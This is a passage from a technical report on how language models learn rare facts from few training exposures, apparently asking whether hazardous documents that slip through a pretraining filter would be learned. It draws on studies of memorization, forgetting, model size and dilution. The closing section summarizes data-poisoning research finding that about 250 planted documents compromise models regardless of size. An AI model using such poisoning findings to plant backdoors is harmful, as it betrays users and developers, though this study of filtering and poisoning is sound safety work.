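Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, found signs that total parameters also affect the rate. They repeated the training data different numbers of times while keeping the total number of tokens fixed, and compared dense and mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters. The mixture-of-experts models began to overfit after fewer repetitions, meaning that their loss on new text rose as they memorized the training data. With 80 million active parameters, they were noticeably worse after 4 repetitions, whereas the dense model could be trained on about 8 before this happened.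 A dense model with 200 million parameters behaved like something between two mixture-of-experts models with 158 million and 244 million total parameters, although each of those had only 80 million active.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about rare facts, because Jha and colleagues repeated whole datasets and measured loss. It also doesn't contradict the slow learning that Allen-Zhu found. A mixture-of-experts model could learn faster than a dense model of its active size but slower than one of its total size, and most of these results are consistent with this. If so, a developer using a billion-parameter proxy for a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, should expect the effect of size to be between that of a fiftyfold and a thousandfold increase. Counting only the active parameters would be risky, because Li's results on real rare facts fit the total count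 better.

### What this suggests for 20 exposures

The table below brings together the results that give an accuracy, or something close to one, at a known or estimated number of exposures.

| Study | Parameters | Material | Exposures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 1M to 500M | Invented biographies only | 100 | 1 bit stored per parameter |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 1M to 500M | Invented biographies only | 1,000 | 2 bits stored per parameter |
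| Nguyen and colleagues | 57M | Random bits, after the switch | 1, in the best cases | 90% of bits correct |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.6B | Queries and page codes | 2 | 20.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.6B | Queries and page codes | 16 | 67.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | 14B | Queries and page codes | 2 | 64.3% |
| Lu and Zhang | About 40M | Invented biographies in web text | About 10 to 100 | 20% to 80% |
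| Christoph and colleagues | 208M, 360M | Real facts in Wikipedia | 20 sentences | 36%, 39% (fitted curves) |
| Gu and colleagues | 2.2B | Real facts in web text | Mostly 20 documents or fewer | 27% to 28% |

Only the last two rows cover real facts in natural text, and their exposure counts are estimates. Lu and Zhang's row has exact counts, but its documents are artificial ones placed among natural text. The other rows use no natural text, though they include the only comparison across a wide range of model sizes.

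The bottom three rows agree surprisingly well. Interpolating between Lu and Zhang's figures gives roughly 40% at 20 exposures, so small models score between about 25% and 40% in all three rows. The tests differ in difficulty, and some of the correct answers in Christoph and colleagues' test were guesses. Still, none of these rows suggests that 20 exposures are too few for a model to learn anything.

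How much a larger model would improve on this depends on how steeply the threshold falls with size. The retrieval picture of Smith and colleagues gave a power of between −0.2 and −0.5, and the web-page study gives about −0.66. For a full model a thousand times larger than the proxy, the three values have very different consequences:

| Threshold proportional to | Reduction in the threshold | 20 exposures are enough for the full model if the proxy's threshold is below |
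|---|---|---|
| P^(−0.2) | 4 times | 80 |
| P^(−0.5) | 32 times | 630 |
| P^(−0.66) | 95 times | 1,900 |

Christoph and colleagues' two LLaMA models would give an even steeper exponent, about −1.4. Over a thousandfold increase in model size, however, that exponent would put the threshold below one exposure, which is impossible. The web-page study covers a wider range of model sizes but still stops at 14 billion parameters.

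The proxy needs more than 20 exposures to learn a fact, but its threshold could be 30 or 3,000. A developer could narrow this range by inserting harmless invented facts into the proxy's training data 20, 100, 500 and 2,000 times and testing which ones it learns. If the proxy needs 100 exposures, 20 leaked documents are probably enough for the full model under all but the flattest of the table's assumptions. If it needs 3,000, 20 documents are probably too few under any of them.

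The evidence from natural text also makes the proxy's score of zero look odd, because the proxy has a billion parameters, more than most of the models that learned a quarter or more of such facts. The test may have been harder, or the proxy may have been bad at answering questions. Exposures are also much further apart in the developer's corpus than in these experiments. A fact with 20 exposures appeared about once every 50 million tokens in Lu and Zhang's training data and about once every 250 million in Christoph and colleagues'. It would appear about once every 500 billion in the developer's corpus, which leaves thousands of times more unrelated training in which the model could forget it.

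## Whether a fact is retained between one exposure and the next

The effect of long gaps between leaked documents depends on retention, which is how much of what a model learns from one exposure remains at the next. If retention is high, 20 exposures add up much as they do in experiments with short gaps. If it is close to zero, 20 exposures teach the model little more than one. Retention also seems to depend on model size, so a large model may both learn more from each document and keep more of it until the next.

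### Why training on other text erases a fact

After a model trains on a document about the Port Ansel bell, updates on recipes or football reports change many of the same parameters. Changes unrelated to the bell act like noise and gradually degrade what the model learned about it. The damage is worse if the model was already using those parameters to predict common text. In that case, training on the bell document made those predictions slightly worse, so every later update on common text pushes the parameters back toward their earlier values.

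*Why Larger Models Learn More* gives a very small example of this. A model has a single neuron and two tasks, one common and one rare, which need the neuron to point in perpendicular directions. It normally points in the common task's direction. An update on the rare task turns it by a small angle θ₀, and each update on the common task then turns it part of the way back. With a learning rate of η, the angle left after G common updates is

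θ_G ≈ (1 − 2η)^G · θ₀ ≈ e^(−2ηG) · θ₀

If η is 0.01, about 37% of the angle remains after 50 common updates and 1% after 230. If the model has two neurons, each can specialize in one task, and the rare task keeps its neuron.

Real training also includes weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every update. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that in the Pythia models, other training text and weight decay worked most strongly against memorized passages with many copies. This suggests that repetition helps a model keep such passages.

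Retention also depends on what text the model sees between exposures. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model one fact and then ten others. The model then answered correctly about the first fact 8% to 9% of the time if they had taught the later facts by repeating a single statement, and 44% to 48% of the time if they had used varied examples. How they had taught the first fact made little difference. A statement could also remain more probable than before training even after the model could no longer answer questions about it correctly. A model that fails a test may therefore still have a trace of the fact for the next exposure to build on.

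### Early evidence that larger models forget less

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) studied models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a token as memorized if it was the model's top prediction. On a Wikipedia collection of about 103 million tokens, larger models needed fewer passes to memorize 90% of the text, even at the same learning rate. A 355-million-parameter model memorized nouns and numbers first, which is a concern because a hazardous fact is often a name or a quantity.

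Tirumala and colleagues measured forgetting by interrupting training, training the model once on a batch of new text, and then returning to the original data. The memorized share of the new batch fell quickly, then leveled off at what they call the forgetting baseline. This baseline was higher in larger models.

Part of that difference may arise because larger models also correctly predict more tokens in text they have never trained on. The baseline would therefore probably rise with model size even if all the models forgot the batch completely.

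The team also tested repetition on the smallest model. Training on the batch several times in a row raised the baseline by about a percentage point. Spreading the repetitions out raised it by only about a tenth as much, whatever the spacing, so separate exposures barely accumulated in a model of that size.

### How long an invented fact lasts

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured how models forget new facts during realistic pretraining. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model family, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and continued the original training with 120 invented passages added, including one about a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 updates apart, either in the same words or paraphrased. Training then continued for another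 1,500 updates without them. After each update, the team measured the log-probability of the correct ending for each test sentence. Some test sentences came straight from the passages, some were paraphrases, and some required the model to combine several statements.

The log-probability jumped after each exposure and then declined until the next one. The gains accumulated over ten exposures because the model had not lost all of one jump before the next. The jumps were larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one. They did not grow with further pretraining, which fits poorly with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that models memorize random sequences faster with practice.

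Exact copies produced larger initial gains than paraphrases, but those gains usually faded faster, and by the end of the run the remaining gains were similar. Removing repeated text through deduplication therefore offers limited protection against a fact that many documents state in different words.

Chang and colleagues measured what share of the total gain was left t updates after the last peak. This share, R, fell in nearly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of t:

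R(t) ≈ R(1) − a · log₁₀ t

In the 7-billion-parameter model, after 500 billion tokens of pretraining and ten paraphrased exposures, a was 0.23 for paraphrased test sentences. The fitted line gives about 53% retained after 100 updates, 30% after 1,000 and 7% after 10,000. It reaches zero after roughly 21,000 updates, or 87 billion tokens at about 4 million tokens per update.

### A limit on the gap between exposures

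Chang and colleagues propose that a model cannot learn a fact if the gaps between exposures are too long, because it loses what it gained from each exposure before the next. They call the longest gap that still allows learning the learnability threshold. If they are right, longer training doesn't help with such a fact unless the gaps get shorter.

This table shows the limit, in tokens, at which each fitted line reaches zero for paraphrased test sentences after paraphrased exposures. The last column divides the developer's 10 trillion tokens by this limit to give the number of evenly spaced documents needed to keep the gaps between them within it.

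| Model | Tokens of earlier pretraining | Longest workable gap | Documents needed in 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 500 billion | 22 billion tokens | 460 |
| 1B | 1.5 trillion | 85 billion tokens | 120 |
| 7B | 500 billion | 87 billion tokens | 115 |
| 7B | 1.5 trillion | 295 billion tokens | 34 |
| 7B, small batches | 500 billion | 2.5 billion tokens | 4,100 |
| 7B, small batches | 1.5 trillion | 3.2 billion tokens | 3,200 |

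With 20 leaked documents, the average gap of 500 billion tokens is too long for any model in the table to retain the fact until the next exposure. But documents arrive at irregular intervals, and if their order is random, about 3 of the 19 gaps would be shorter than 87 billion tokens and 8 or 9 would be shorter than 295 billion. Even on this hypothesis, a 7-billion-parameter model would sometimes build on an earlier exposure.

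At the same stage of pretraining, the limit is about four times longer in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter model. If it kept growing with size at that rate, it would pass 500 billion tokens between 16 billion and 80 billion parameters. The developer's proxy would then lose nearly everything between exposures, while the full model, with a trillion parameters, would not. This is a very rough projection from two sizes. OLMo's training recipe also gives the smaller model a higher learning rate, which speeds up forgetting, so some of the fourfold difference may not come from size.

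Chang and colleagues also reduced the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128. This made the jumps larger but shortened the limit by a factor of about 35 for the earlier checkpoint and 90 for the later one. Much of the reduction arises because the limit is measured in tokens, and smaller batches produce 16 times as many updates from the same text. Measured in updates, the limit for the earlier checkpoint only halved. A developer using very large batches would make fewer updates between exposures, although each leaked document would also make up a smaller part of its batch.

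It is doubtful that a strict limit exists. Chang and colleagues tracked forgetting for only about 1,500 updates, or 6 billion tokens, and estimated the limits by extending the fitted lines, 14 to 47 times further for the larger model with normal batches. They describe the decline as a power law, which would never reach zero, but they fitted a logarithmic formula, which must eventually cross it.

The difference matters for the developer. Under a power law that starts at 100% and passes through the fitted value at 1,500 updates, about 12% of the gain from an exposure would remain after 500 billion tokens. If these remainders add up, 20 evenly spaced exposures would together leave about 1.6 times the gain from one fresh exposure. That is a small gain from 20 documents, but a large model might need only a few exposures, as in the web-page study.

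Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, followed single exposures for longer. They repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a newer 1-billion-parameter model. Before the run, they matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose which document of each pair to insert. They compared this run with the official one, whose data was otherwise the same. Their main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once.

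An exposure raised the probability of the inserted document, but this gain shrank with further training. Of the measured peak, 68% remained after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. True retention was lower because the first measurement came on average about 500 updates after the exposure, when some forgetting had already happened.

The last of these figures corresponds to a gap of roughly 25 to 34 billion tokens. The decline is steeper than in the power law above, but it shows no sign of dropping abruptly to zero. If it continued at the pace of the last interval, about 3% would remain after 500 billion tokens. Whether a strict limit exists therefore makes little practical difference for a model with a billion parameters. Neither experiment tested open-ended questions, and a small remaining effect on probability may be too little to produce a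 correct answer.

### Why common text stops overwriting rare text in a wide model

These measurements don't explain why size should improve retention. *Why Larger Models Learn More* proposes a mechanism, using a simplified model that learns 32 tasks at once. Each task consists of several features, and the model's width, N, is the number of features it can hold. The utility of a feature is πλ, where π is how often its task appears and λ is how much the feature contributes to that task. The researchers prove that the best model of width N holds the N features with the highest utility. A narrow model therefore leaves out the features of rare tasks, even with unlimited training.

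The next step concerns how strongly common tasks pull on the model during training. If G is their combined gradient, then

‖G‖ ≤ 2√(λ₁ · δ)

where λ₁ is the utility of the strongest common feature and δ is the part of the common tasks that the model has not yet learned. As δ approaches zero, so does the pull. If the unlearned part shrinks by a factor of 100, the maximum pull falls by a factor of 10. A wide model can learn nearly everything in the common tasks, after which they hardly change it. A narrow model runs out of room first, so δ stays large and the common tasks keep pulling.

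A rare feature survives only if it is worth more to the model than the weakest common feature that the model would otherwise hold. With r marking the rare feature and μ_N standing for the utility of the Nth strongest common feature, the condition is

π_r · λ_r > μ_N

Below that level, the model can still briefly learn the rare feature, but training on common tasks then replaces it. The researchers call this an update-and-forget loop.

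In an invented example, the Nth common feature has a utility of 1/N², and the rare feature has a λ of 1. If the rare feature's task makes up one in 10,000 training examples, its utility is 0.0001, and the model must be slightly more than 100 features wide to keep it. If the task is 100 times rarer, the model must be more than 1,000 features wide. A language model's parameter count grows roughly with the square of its width at a fixed depth, so here a feature that is 100 times rarer needs about 100 times as many parameters. Real text could have a much steeper or flatter distribution of utilities.

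The theory concerns how often a task appears, so the researchers tested the effect of gaps separately. They withheld the rare task for a set number of updates and then put all the missing examples into one batch, which changed the gap but not the overall frequency. Longer gaps left every model with less of the rare task learned at the end of training, but the drop was much steeper in narrow models. With a gap of 1,280 updates, narrow models learned something at each injection but were back near zero before the next one, while wide models retained enough to build on. Since total exposure was the same, the difference must come from retention.

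### Injected tasks in real language models

The researchers then trained OLMo models with nominal sizes of 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They injected two artificial tasks into this text. They picked 100 random words and assigned each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model sees two of the words and has to predict a third that indicates whether the first has the lower value. In the addition task, it has to predict the word whose value is the sum of the two words' values, starting again from 0 after 99. Each task had 10,000 examples, half of them reserved for testing.

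The frequency of task examples ranged across runs from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the less frequent tasks, and they also got the held-out examples right, so they had learned the rule as well as the training examples. The researchers also varied the gap between exposures while keeping the overall frequency constant, from one example in every batch to 100 examples every 100 batches. Short gaps made almost no difference, but longer ones raised the loss on the task.

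They also measured interference directly, in runs with 100 comparison examples every 100 batches. For the neurons most involved in the task, they computed the update direction that would most improve performance on it. They compared this with the direction in which the rest of the text was changing the same neurons, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and about 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

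A positive similarity means that training on ordinary text happens to push the model toward the task. The values in the small model varied widely from batch to batch, and the researchers attribute them to random collisions. The spread is therefore more informative than the average, and it was less than a quarter as large in the larger model. Some of that reduction follows from geometry, because random directions are closer to perpendicular in a space with more dimensions. This fits the proposed mechanism, in which extra width lets a model store rare material where other text rarely disturbs it.

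These results are good evidence that larger models retain more, but the "rare" examples appeared far more often than the leaked documents that concern the developer. One example every ten batches means one every 42 million tokens, or about 5,000 over the whole run. The gap between leaked documents is around 12,000 times longer. The researchers note that they did not test extreme frequencies.

The tasks also follow rules. Each example of the addition task helps the model with all the others, so it can learn the rule from thousands of different examples without retaining any one of them perfectly. Isolated facts don't help in this way, because a model can't work out which note the Port Ansel bell sounds from the notes of other harbor bells. However, a fact may take up far less of the model's capacity than a rule with many parts. A hazardous method falls somewhere between a rule and an isolated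 fact, since much of it may follow from ordinary chemistry or biology that the model already knows.

### Larger and longer-trained models

The experiment stopped at 4 billion parameters and did not include overtrained models, which are trained on far more tokens per parameter than is efficient. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models on one kind of text and then another, and found that overtraining makes a considerable difference. A 6-million-parameter model already trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter was close to its capacity, so it could learn Spanish only by losing some of its English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without losing English, provided the training penalized changes to its earlier predictions. Among models with the same loss before the switch, larger ones forgot less.

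On 10 trillion tokens, the developer's proxy trains on 10,000 tokens per parameter and the full model on only 10. The proxy may therefore have little spare capacity by the time most of the leaked documents arrive, while the full model has plenty. The comparison with Marek and colleagues' results is indirect, because they used much smaller models and an abrupt change of subject. They also found that continuing to train on some of the old material reduced forgetting much more than increasing model size did. Ordinary pretraining constantly repeats common knowledge in this way, but it rarely repeats a fact that appears in only 20 documents.

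Low forgetting over a short period may also be misleading. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) describes models with 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters that seemed to forget very little when trained further on new data. They forgot more with a larger token budget, and the paper calls this forgetting "deferred rather than absent". A large model could likewise retain a leaked fact well through 10 billion tokens of further training and still lose it over 500 billion. None of these experiments measured retention of a single fact over a gap that long.

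### Documents near the end of training

Even a small model won't forget a leaked document that appears late enough in training, because little training follows it. Wei and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and varied when test passages appeared. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter of the run, the final model had not memorized them, even those with 256 copies. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized more than when they were spread over the whole run. Confining the copies to one quarter also shortened the gaps between them, but this was equally true of the first and last quarters, so the difference between those two results comes from timing.

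Other papers give similar evidence. In *LMEnt* (2025), models learned the highest share of facts in the last 20,000 updates, even though the learning rate was lowest then. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, cites evidence that memorization spikes at the end of training and that models gradually forget earlier data unless they train on it again.

The learning rate can cancel this advantage. Developers usually lower it toward the end of training, so a late document changes the parameters less. In Banaei and colleagues' run, where the learning rate fell steadily to zero, documents inserted before update 4,000 had a measured peak effect of 0.084 (average gain in log-probability per token), compared with 0.022 for those inserted after update 20,000. But the early documents kept only 21% of their peak effect until the end, while the late ones kept 82%. The final effects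 were almost equal, so measuring only at the end would have made it look as if the model forgot nothing. This balance depends on the schedule and holds only within the last 50 billion tokens. A document from trillions of tokens earlier would have been forgotten far more.

Many developers end pretraining with a separate stage that has a larger share of scientific text, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their 50 billion annealing tokens. Hazardous papers may also be more common in that stage. If all 20 documents about a fact fell into a stage of that size, the average gap between them would be 2.5 billion tokens, well within the limit for both OLMo sizes with normal batches. Banaei and colleagues repeated scientific papers up to 32 times over 50 billion tokens, and the effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. About 89% of the average effect of a single exposure remained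 after the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

Placing documents late in pretraining solves the retention problem but doesn't increase what a model learns from each exposure. If a small model needs 200 exposures even when they come close together, 20 late documents won't be enough.

Even without a special final stage, some documents fall near the end of training by chance. If a fact has 20 leaked documents in a randomly ordered corpus, there is an 18% chance that at least one falls within the last 1% of training, or 100 billion tokens. Among 100 such hazardous facts, this would happen for about 18. A developer can reduce this risk by using the strictest filter on the last part of the data, which is small enough that the filter would discard little harmless text. The weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* was more lenient in the final stage than before it, so more hazardous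 documents could get through when the model had the least time left to forget them.

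## Whether the number of leaked documents or their share of the training data decides

Developers usually train larger models on more text. If the corpus grows tenfold while the leaked documents stay the same, their share of the tokens falls to a tenth of what it was and the gaps between exposures become ten times longer. This dilution would offset the larger model's greater ability to learn rare facts if learning a fact requires a certain frequency of exposure, but not if it requires only a certain number of exposures.

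### Three ways for a leak to scale

If a model is exposed to a fact n times while training on D billion tokens, the fact's frequency is n/D exposures per billion tokens. If learning depends on the number of exposures, a model of a given size learns the fact once n passes a threshold for that size, however much other text it trains on. If learning depends on the fact's share of the training data, the model learns it only when n/D is above a threshold frequency, and longer training at a lower frequency doesn't help.

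*Effective Frontiers* (2026), a theoretical paper, works out the count view. In its model, a network learns a pattern once the pattern has appeared at least m times, so a corpus twice as large halves the frequency that a pattern needs. Suppose the frequency of the k-th most common pattern is proportional to k^(−α). The network then learns the patterns up to a rank of about

k ∝ (D/m)^(1/α)

A higher m delays rare patterns, but more text always reaches further into the tail.

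The leak may also grow with the corpus. If a developer crawls ten times as much of the web and the filter's recall stays the same, about ten times as many hazardous documents get through. The count then rises while the frequency stays constant:

| Corpus | Exposures per fact | Exposures per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens | 20 | 0.02 |
| 10 trillion tokens, same leaked documents | 20 | 0.002 |
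| 10 trillion tokens, ten times as many leaked documents | 200 | 0.02 |

Extra text protects the model only in the middle row, and only if learning depends on the leaked documents' share of the training data. That row may be realistic for a fact found in a handful of papers, but a fact that new websites keep restating is closer to the last row. The number of leaked documents could even grow faster than the corpus. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) measured near-duplicates in a deduplicated corpus and found that their rate followed a predictable law as the corpus grew, then began to increase exponentially.

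### A model that learned almost nothing from 3,000 exposures

The main evidence that share decides comes from an experiment by Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They trained Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on web text mixed with invented biographies. The biographies resembled those used by Allen-Zhu and Li, and their wording varied from one exposure to the next. They tested each model by giving it the start of a sentence and requiring the exact answer.

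Most runs lasted 32 billion tokens. The web text was nearly all new to the model, while the team repeated 320,000 biographies as often as necessary to fill a chosen token share. At any given share, the smallest models scored close to zero, and above a critical size accuracy quickly rose past 60%. For a model with 70 million parameters, accuracy rose just as suddenly with the share:

| Token share of the biographies | Exposures to each biography | Exposures per billion tokens | Accuracy |
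|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 6 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 250 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 300 | 9 | 7.3% |
| 35% | 350 | 11 | 27.5% |
| 40% | 400 | 12.5 | 40.4% |
| 45% | 450 | 14 | 58.1% |

The number of exposures and the biographies' share of the training data rise together in this table, so it can't show which one matters. To separate them, the team extended the run with a 20% share of biographies to 512 billion tokens. Accuracy was still near zero, even though each biography appeared about 3,000 times. In other runs, they held the count at about 400 exposures per biography and changed only the share. Accuracy was 0.5% with a 20% share, 39.7% with 40% and 87.1% with 80%, compared with 0.4% for random guessing.

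If only the number of leaked documents mattered, halving their share would double the training needed to reach a given accuracy. This was roughly true for shares above 40%. Below that, the required training grew much faster, and at 25% it was more than twice what an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares predicted. So in this experiment, accuracy depended on the number of documents at high shares but on the share itself at low ones.

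Whether a model learns a fact seems to depend on how often that fact appears, not on how much of the data covers the subject as a whole. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on data that was 20% biographies and varied the number of people described. With 800,000 people, each biography appeared about 80 times, and the model learned about 2% of the facts. With 720,000 people, each appeared about 89 times, and it learned about 71%. Dropping a tenth of the biographies greatly increased the total number of facts the model knew, because the remaining ones appeared slightly more often.

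The total size of a leak is therefore a poor guide to its danger. In the running example, 2,000 leaked documents cover 100 facts, with 20 documents for each. If the filter instead missed 500 documents about each of four facts, the leak would be the same size, but each of those facts would appear in 25 times as many documents.

### Why a model ignores facts that it has room for

The 70-million-parameter model had enough capacity for all 320,000 biographies. Each biography contains about 46 bits, so together they contain about 15 million bits. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the model could store roughly 140 million bits.

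Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack with the items that have the most value for their weight. A model with limited capacity reaches the lowest loss by storing whatever reduces the loss most per bit. Storing one bit about a fact reduces the average loss in proportion to the fact's frequency. Storing one more bit about ordinary web text reduces it less in a larger model, which has already captured the most useful regularities.

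Suppose a model with capacity M has a loss on web text of C + A·M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants. One more bit of capacity then reduces that loss by

A·α·M^(−(α+1))

A fact is worth storing only if its frequency, f, gives a larger reduction per bit. The threshold frequency is therefore

f ∝ M^(−(α+1))

With an α of 0.28, a model with ten times the capacity gains about one-nineteenth as much from learning another bit of web text. If a bit of web text helped the small model ten times as much as a bit about a fact, then the bit about the fact helps the large model about twice as much as a bit of web text, so the large model should learn the fact.

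All the biographies in the main runs were equally frequent and complex, so they became worth learning at almost the same point, which explains the sudden jump. Hazardous facts vary in frequency and complexity, so a model's average score on them would probably rise gradually even if each fact had its own sharp threshold.

The argument applies to the best possible model of a given capacity after sufficient training. It gives a condition for a fact to be worth storing, but not the number of exposures training needs to store it. The condition resembles the one that *Why Larger Models Learn More* derives for features.

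### The fitted law

To measure the threshold frequency directly, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, with some groups appearing far more often than others. All the biographies together made up 1% of the training text. For each model size, they went down the groups from the most to the least frequent and noted where accuracy first fell below 80%. The result was

f ∝ P^(−1.152)

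where P is the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in size lowers the threshold frequency about 14-fold. As a check, the team separately measured how loss on web text falls with size, which gave an α of 0.283 and so a predicted exponent of 1.283. That is fairly close to the fitted one.

Their other runs suggest a smaller exponent. By interpolation, the 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy at about 15 exposures per billion tokens and the 410-million-parameter model at about 2.7, which gives an exponent of about 0.95. Comparing the frequencies at which the two models first began to learn gives only about 0.7. These are rough figures from runs that used different numbers of biographies, but they show that the exponent is less certain than its three decimal places suggest.

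The team also looked for the pattern in real models, using Mallen and colleagues' PopQA questions. For each model, they found how popular an entity had to be, in Wikipedia page views, for accuracy to reach 60%. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, this threshold generally fell with model size along a straight line on logarithmic scales. But the relationship among real models is loose. The slope differed between families, and when the team used a single line fitted to 30 models to estimate GPT-4's size, they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% confidence interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

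The results of Smith and colleagues on scholarly references imply a much steeper trade-off. They estimate slopes of 0.224 for each tenfold increase in the size of a Llama model and 0.080 for each tenfold increase in the number of works on a topic. A model ten times larger would therefore recall references equally well on a topic with about 600 times fewer works. This figure probably overstates the benefit of size for a single fact. A topic with more works also has more distinct references to learn, so the number of documents citing any one of them rises much more slowly than the number of works.

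### Dilution in models with 8 billion parameters

To test dilution in their Hubble models, Wei and colleagues inserted the same passages, biographies and test questions, with up to 256 copies of each, into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The inserted text made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. At the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus memorized less than the one trained on the smaller corpus on nearly every test. The researchers concluded that the risk of memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to corpus size, and they recommend diluting sensitive text by training on more data.

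The experiment shows that the number of leaked documents alone doesn't determine how much a model memorizes. It doesn't show that their share of the training data alone does, because both models memorized more as copies were added, and two corpus sizes are too few to reveal a threshold frequency. Copies were also farther apart in the larger corpus, so some of the effect may be ordinary forgetting.

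The Hubble results also allow a rough check of the fitted law at a larger size. Starting from 9 exposures per billion tokens at 70 million parameters, the law predicts a threshold of about 0.04 per billion for an 8-billion-parameter model, or 4 copies in 100 billion tokens. In the Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss on inserted Wikipedia passages became measurably lower at 4 copies. At 16 copies, the model nearly always chose the right detail about a person when given the rest of the biography and a list of possible answers. This test is much easier than an open question, but the law's prediction seems roughly right.

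Wei and colleagues also compared models of different sizes trained on the same 500-billion-token corpus. They used membership inference, a statistical test of whether a model trained on a given text. The scores below, from one of four versions of the test, give the probability that it ranks a biography from the training data above one the model never trained on, so 0.5 is chance.

| Copies of the biography | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
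|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-billion-parameter model | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 8-billion-parameter model | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Interpolation suggests that the smaller model needs three to four times as many copies as the larger one to reach the same score. The larger model has about seven times as many parameters, so the number of copies needed is roughly inversely proportional to model size raised to a power between 0.55 and 0.75. This is close to the exponent of 0.66 from the web-page study by Xu and colleagues, although membership inference detects only a trace of a text and doesn't test whether the model can answer a question about it.

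### What happens when size and text grow together

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) tested larger models trained on more data, the combination that developers face in practice. The experiment measured how much better models did on benchmark questions inserted into their training data than on similar questions they had not trained on. This advantage grew with model size when the corpus was held fixed, but showed no clear trend when the number of training tokens grew in proportion to the parameters.

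Such a result is to be expected if the share decides and the fitted law holds. With tokens proportional to parameters, the frequency of a fixed set of documents falls as 1/P, while the threshold frequency falls as P^(−1.152). The number of exposures the model needs is the threshold frequency multiplied by the number of tokens, so

T ∝ P^(−1.152) · P = P^(−0.152)

A model 20 times larger, trained on 20 times as much text, would need about a third fewer exposures, a difference that could easily go undetected in a noisy experiment. Under this kind of scaling, dilution cancels most of the larger model's advantage. With the flatter exponent of 0.95, dilution would slightly outweigh that advantage.

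Dilution is easier to see when the amount of text grows faster than the model. In the 2024 study, a 124-million-parameter model trained on 7 billion tokens did 5 percentage points better on questions that appeared four times. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 210 billion tokens. The text grew about 30-fold and the model about 12-fold, and the advantage from four appearances shrank to about 1 point. The advantage from 144 appearances was still 19 points.

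In the same training run, they tried to find out how often a model must be trained on a fact to learn it. Every 1,000 updates, an algorithm measured the probability the model assigned to some invented facts and adjusted how often texts about them appeared. By the end, these texts had made up 26 million of the 210 billion tokens, and the model answered 25% of the questions about them correctly. The leaked documents in the running example together make up a share of the training tokens about 600 times smaller.

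### Documents that all teach the same pattern

The evidence that the number of documents decides, rather than their share, comes from data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 planted documents compromised models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

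This seems hard to reconcile with the 70-million-parameter model, which learned almost nothing from 3,000 exposures. One reason for the difference is that those exposures were too infrequent for that model. In the largest corpus, which had 260 billion tokens, 250 documents is about one per billion tokens. The fitted law puts the threshold for a 13-billion-parameter model to learn a fact at around 0.02 per billion, so frequency would not have been an obstacle even if the documents had taught a fact. The number of exposures could therefore be what mattered in that case.

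A distinctive pattern is also easier to store than a fact. If every document contains the same simple pattern, storing it takes few bits and improves many predictions. Little else in the training data resembles the pattern, so training on ordinary text hardly interferes with it. A fact such as the note of the Port Ansel bell improves the prediction of only a token or two, and the model has to distinguish it from the notes of all the other bells in the training data.

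Gu and colleagues give a harmless example of how large this difference can be. They trained a 70-million-parameter model on lists of 30 numbers, each with its largest number given as the answer. The model reached 60% accuracy on new lists after fewer than 3,500 different examples, which made up less than 0.01% of its training text. A model of the same size learned practically no biographies when they made up 20% of its training text. The number task also had a threshold, but a far lower one.

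Leaked documents probably teach both general patterns and specific facts. Many use the same vocabulary and describe similar procedures, which a model may learn from all 2,000 documents together. A particular temperature or quantity appears in only 20 of them, and it competes with other facts for the model's capacity. The poisoning result is therefore better evidence about how models learn the general outline of a hazardous subject than about how they learn its details.

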